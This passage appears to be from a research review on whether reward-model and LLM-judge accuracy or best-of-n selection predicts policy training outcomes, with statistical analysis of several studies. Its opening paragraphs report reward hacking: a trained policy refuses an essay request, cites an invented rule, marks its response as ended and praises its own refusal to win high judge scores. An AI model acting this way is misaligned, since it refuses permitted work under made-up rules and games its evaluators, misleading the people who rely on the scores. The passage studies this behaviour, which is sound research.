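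The policies whose scores kept rising did so without learning to write better responses. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one of these policies and found a similar trick in all of them. For example, when a prompt asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, added a line marking the end of its response, and then praised its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave such outputs high scores even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to guard against the trick.

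The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the responses of this policy, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That score was higher than Gemini 2.5's.

So none of these judges produced a good policy by the end of training, and the rising scores are mainly evidence that the judge and the grader shared a weakness. The judges that had trained on GPT-OSS-120B's analyses had probably learned its weaknesses along with its standards. A selection test on the untrained policy would almost certainly have missed the problem, because the policy needed hundreds of steps to develop the trick, and what Lyu and colleagues call exposure was close to zero at the start.

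The results of Zhang and colleagues support accuracy as a predictor of training results more than their main conclusion suggests. Ratings trained better policies than true-or-false verdicts without being more accurate. But in two other comparisons they ran, higher accuracy tended to accompany better training results.

Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings and the best policies in 12 of 16. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave a better policy in only six of 16. Many of the differences between policies were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

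One of their settings also suggests that tied rewards don't always ruin training. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers from Qwen3-1.7B without explaining itself first, it gave every response the same reward in 39% of groups, compared with 6% when it explained first. Yet the two trained policies had almost identical scores, 0.262 and 0.261 on one medical test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other.

A better benchmark may narrow the gap between a judge's benchmark accuracy and the results of optimizing against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing benchmarks as only weakly correlated with the performance of optimized policies. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, reports a strong correlation for its own benchmark, RewardMATH, and a weak one for RewardBench.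 It recommends comparing one solution with many others, and choosing right and wrong solutions that look alike. But its experiments optimize policies with best-of-n selection as well as PPO training, so the strong correlation need not hold for training alone.

### The best-of-n gain and the trained policy

The most direct evidence is in an appendix by Malik and colleagues, which lists best-of-16 and PPO results for the same 17 reward models. Both tests started from the same policy but used somewhat different sets of tasks. Malik and colleagues compare each set of results with benchmark scores. They don't calculate how well the best-of-16 results predict the PPO results, but readers can do so from the listed scores.

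| Reward models included | Selection and PPO | Benchmark and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Without the worst | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Without the two worst | −0.41 | −0.31 |

The correlation of 0.85 depends almost entirely on one very poor reward model. It scored 20.8 in selection, while every other model scored at least 39, and PPO against it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Without that model, selection predicted the PPO results no better than the benchmark did. The negative correlations in the last row come from only 15 reward models and could be due to chance.

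Selection predicted training results better when the reward model matched the policy and the prompts. Among the 12 matching reward models, including the three bad ones, the correlation between selection and PPO results was 0.97, and it was still 0.82 without the worst one. Among the nine good ones it was about −0.1, but their PPO results were so close together that there was little to predict. Selection also ranked one of the bad reward models above a good one, with scores of 49.8 and 48.0, but the policies trained with them scored 56.4 and 60.2, respectively.

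Among the five mismatched reward models, the ranking by selection result was the exact reverse of the ranking by PPO result. The three Llama-based reward models had the best selection results of all 17, but they improved the policy by no more than 2.3 points, while the good matching models improved it by more than five.

The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the starting policy's responses but poor at improving that policy through PPO. The 16 candidates came from the same policy that PPO then trained, so testing the judge on the wrong policy's responses can't explain the failure. The problem arose as training changed the responses, or from the way the algorithm used the scores, and a selection test on the starting policy doesn't measure either of these.

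### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues compared selection with training earlier, using human votes as the outcome. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it with DPO. In each pair, the preferred response was the one the reward model ranked highest of 16, and the rejected response came from a random position in the ranking. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained policies without knowing which was which.

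Frick and colleagues then compared dozens of measurements of the reward models with the voters' ranking. The best predictor was accuracy on pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. They reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the final ranking. The three best-of-32 measures, which summarize the selection curves on tasks with checkable answers, predicted the ranking less well.

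Frick and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people don't always prefer the correct answer. This is convincing but incomplete. Chatbot Arena users supplied both the labels for the winning measure and the votes on the trained policies, so any stylistic preferences they had would affect both. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the preference measures predicted the outcome slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before.

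But accuracy also predicted training results better than the best-of-32 measures did on the correctness tasks, where both used the same responses and answer keys. A difference between correctness and preference therefore can't explain why accuracy was the better predictor there.

The other explanation is that DPO learns offline, from a fixed set of responses, so a measure of how the judge behaves under heavy optimization may not matter. This seems right for the parts of the curve where true quality falls. It is less convincing for the rest, because the preferred response in every pair was a best-of-16 pick, so a reward model that picked better responses should have supplied better training data.

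Noise probably also contributed. Each benchmark had about 500 prompts, and the value at n = 32 uses one selected response per prompt, so its standard error is about two percentage points. Pairwise accuracy used five pairs per prompt. The area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, used all 32 responses and was the most consistent predictor on the correctness tasks. The selection curves may therefore have measured something relevant, but less precisely.

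Poor results on code had surprisingly little effect on how voters ranked the trained policies. On MBPP+, many reward models picked worse programs as n increased. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program in only 44% of pairs, which is worse than chance, yet voters ranked the policy trained with it third out of nine. Most of the training prompts came from ordinary Chatbot Arena conversations, none came from MBPP+, and the votes covered every kind of request. A decline like this on code would matter much more to a developer planning to train a coding model.

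Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit weakness in any one area during training. That explanation fits PPO or GRPO better than DPO.

The nine policies were also hard to tell apart. Their Arena scores ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, which means the best policy would win only about 56% of votes against the worst. The untrained policy scored 1,178, so four of the nine reward models seem to have brought no improvement. Those four policies scored within four points of one another, and each score had a margin of error of about ten, so their order in the final ranking was largely luck that no test could have predicted.

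### Small selection tests and prompted judges

Wen and colleagues included one measure based on selection, a best-of-5 score, among the metrics they compared with PPO results. Its correlation was 0.67, the same as for accuracy on five responses per prompt, compared with 0.64 for accuracy on two responses. Most of the other metrics they calculated from five responses had correlations between 0.66 and 0.69, so selection at n = 5 predicted PPO results about as well as the other metrics did.

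Their ten reward models were unusually similar. All started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was also the policy, and they differed only in how many training labels were wrong. Judges in practice also differ in size, base model, training data and the spread of their scores. The results of Malik and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model alone can reverse the ranking, and theorems by Razin and colleagues show why the spread of scores could matter too.

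These direct comparisons all used trained reward models. Zhang and colleagues ran both selection and training tests with prompted judges, but not in a way that allows the results to be compared. In their selection test, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B chose among up to 40 answers to each of 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. On a 100-point scale, the chosen answers scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single answer at n = 4 and 17.2 points higher at n = 40.

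Those gains came under favourable conditions. The judge had the same question-specific rubric that the grader later used. GPT-OSS-20B also belongs to the same model family as the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and may share some of its biases. Any advantage from this was not enough to put GPT-OSS-20B ahead when Zhang and colleagues tried beam search, in which the judge repeatedly chooses among unfinished answers. The Qwen judge did better than GPT-OSS-20B in all 12 of those comparisons with the same grader.

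A judge that selects well among complete answers may still do poorly at a closely related task, such as guiding beam search. Picking among complete answers always beat a single answer, but when the judges guided Llama 3.1 8B through scientific questions with beam search, the answers scored below a single ordinary answer at every budget tested. With GPT-OSS-20B and the smallest budget, the score fell from 55.1 to 40.5.

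GPT-OSS-20B is the only judge used in both the selection and the training experiments. It gave each answer one overall score from 0 to 100 for selection, but judged each criterion separately for training. The two sets of results also don't seem to be on the same scale. In the selection experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 36.5 on science before any training, while in the GRPO experiment it scored about 30 to 35 after training. The difference probably reflects different questions and grading rather than harm from training. One judge is not enough to show whether judges that select better answers are also more useful for training.

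### How many judges a reliable answer would take

With only nine judges, even a high correlation is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true interval for Frick and colleagues is probably wider, because they looked at dozens of combinations of measure and subject, and the best of so many would have a fairly high correlation by luck alone.

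The study by Wen and colleagues is similarly smaller than its 90 combinations suggest, because they all draw on the same ten reward models. A model that happened to train badly would affect 18 combinations, nine as the judge and nine as the gold model.

A study would need about 29 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between selection and training results, and about 85 judges if the correlation were 0.3. The judges should also be ones a developer might seriously choose between, because adding a few terrible ones raises the correlation without making that choice easier.

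Such a study would require a lot of computing time. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train a policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, and a full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. That is about 7,680 processor-hours for one judge and one policy, or more than 220,000 for 29 judges. Reward models that output a single number would take much less computing time to run, but each would still need a separate policy training run.
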